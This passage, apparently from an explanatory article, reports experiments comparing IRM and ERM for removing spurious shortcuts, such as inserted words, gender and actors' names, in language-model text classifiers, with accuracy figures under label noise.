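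With a hidden variable, this search contradicts the main experiment. ERM beat IRM at all four values of λ, on every task and at every level of label noise, although the paper's text states that IRM consistently did better. On news articles with 20% label noise, ERM scored 81.4% in the search but only 24.4% in the main experiment, while IRM scored 77.0% in the search at λ = 100. IRM's advantage under this mechanism therefore depends on details of the set-up, and three of the nine wins are less secure than the rest.

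### The gap between domains and the noise in the labels

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the two training domains while keeping the average strength of the shortcut fixed. Without a difference to detect, IRM performs like ERM. IRM often began to discard the shortcut when the difference was still small, and accuracy on reversed data tended to rise as the difference grew.

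As in the two-bit example, smaller gaps require a larger λ. If the gap is halved, λ must be about four times as large to have the same effect on a predictor that is optimal on the pooled data. These experiments had at least 70,000 training texts and only 768 weights per output, which made small gaps easier to detect and kept the model from memorizing the data. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM may behave differently when training changes the whole language model.

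Label noise hurt ERM much more than IRM. For book reviews with a shortcut derived from the label, ERM's accuracy on reversed data in the λ search fell from 41.2% without noise to 6.1% with 25% noise, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. But on news articles without noise, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM only 73.3% at λ = 100. This agrees with the results on images, where IRM was also less useful when the labels were clean.

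### Gender and actors' names as shortcuts

Inserted words like "moon" have little to do with the task, so two further experiments used more realistic shortcuts. The first used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Each task paired a profession whose biographies are mostly of men with one whose biographies are mostly of women. The person's gender matched the profession's majority gender in 99% of biographies in one training domain, 80% in the other and 0% in the test data.

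Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy on the reversed data from ERM's 43.4% to 78.8%, with an improvement for every pair. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), presumably because ERM relies more on gender when the professions are hard to tell apart. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 8.4% for ERM.

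The correlation with gender is real, but the researchers strengthened it by resampling and added 25% label noise to make gender competitive with each profession's vocabulary as a predictor. They also used a λ of 1,000, ten times the earlier value. The experiment therefore shows that IRM can remove a natural cue under favourable conditions, but not that it would help on the original data.

In the second experiment, 5% of the film reviews in each training domain contained an inserted actor's name. The name was Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones for all of these reviews in one domain and 85% of them in the other. The language model may already associate these names with particular kinds of film. The table gives percent accuracy on test reviews with different names.

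| Name in the review | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted name | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name that fits the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name that contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

IRM made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews by four points. A weaker penalty of λ = 10 gave slightly better overall accuracy than ERM (74.5% against 73.9%) but removed only about a fifth of the average loss from misleading names.

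That average also combines different effects on the two classes. At λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. The model had begun to use Adam Sandler's name as a sign of a positive review. At λ = 75, misleading names had almost no effect on positive reviews but still lowered accuracy on negative ones by 12.4 points. Thus, none of the penalties tested removed the shortcut for both classes.
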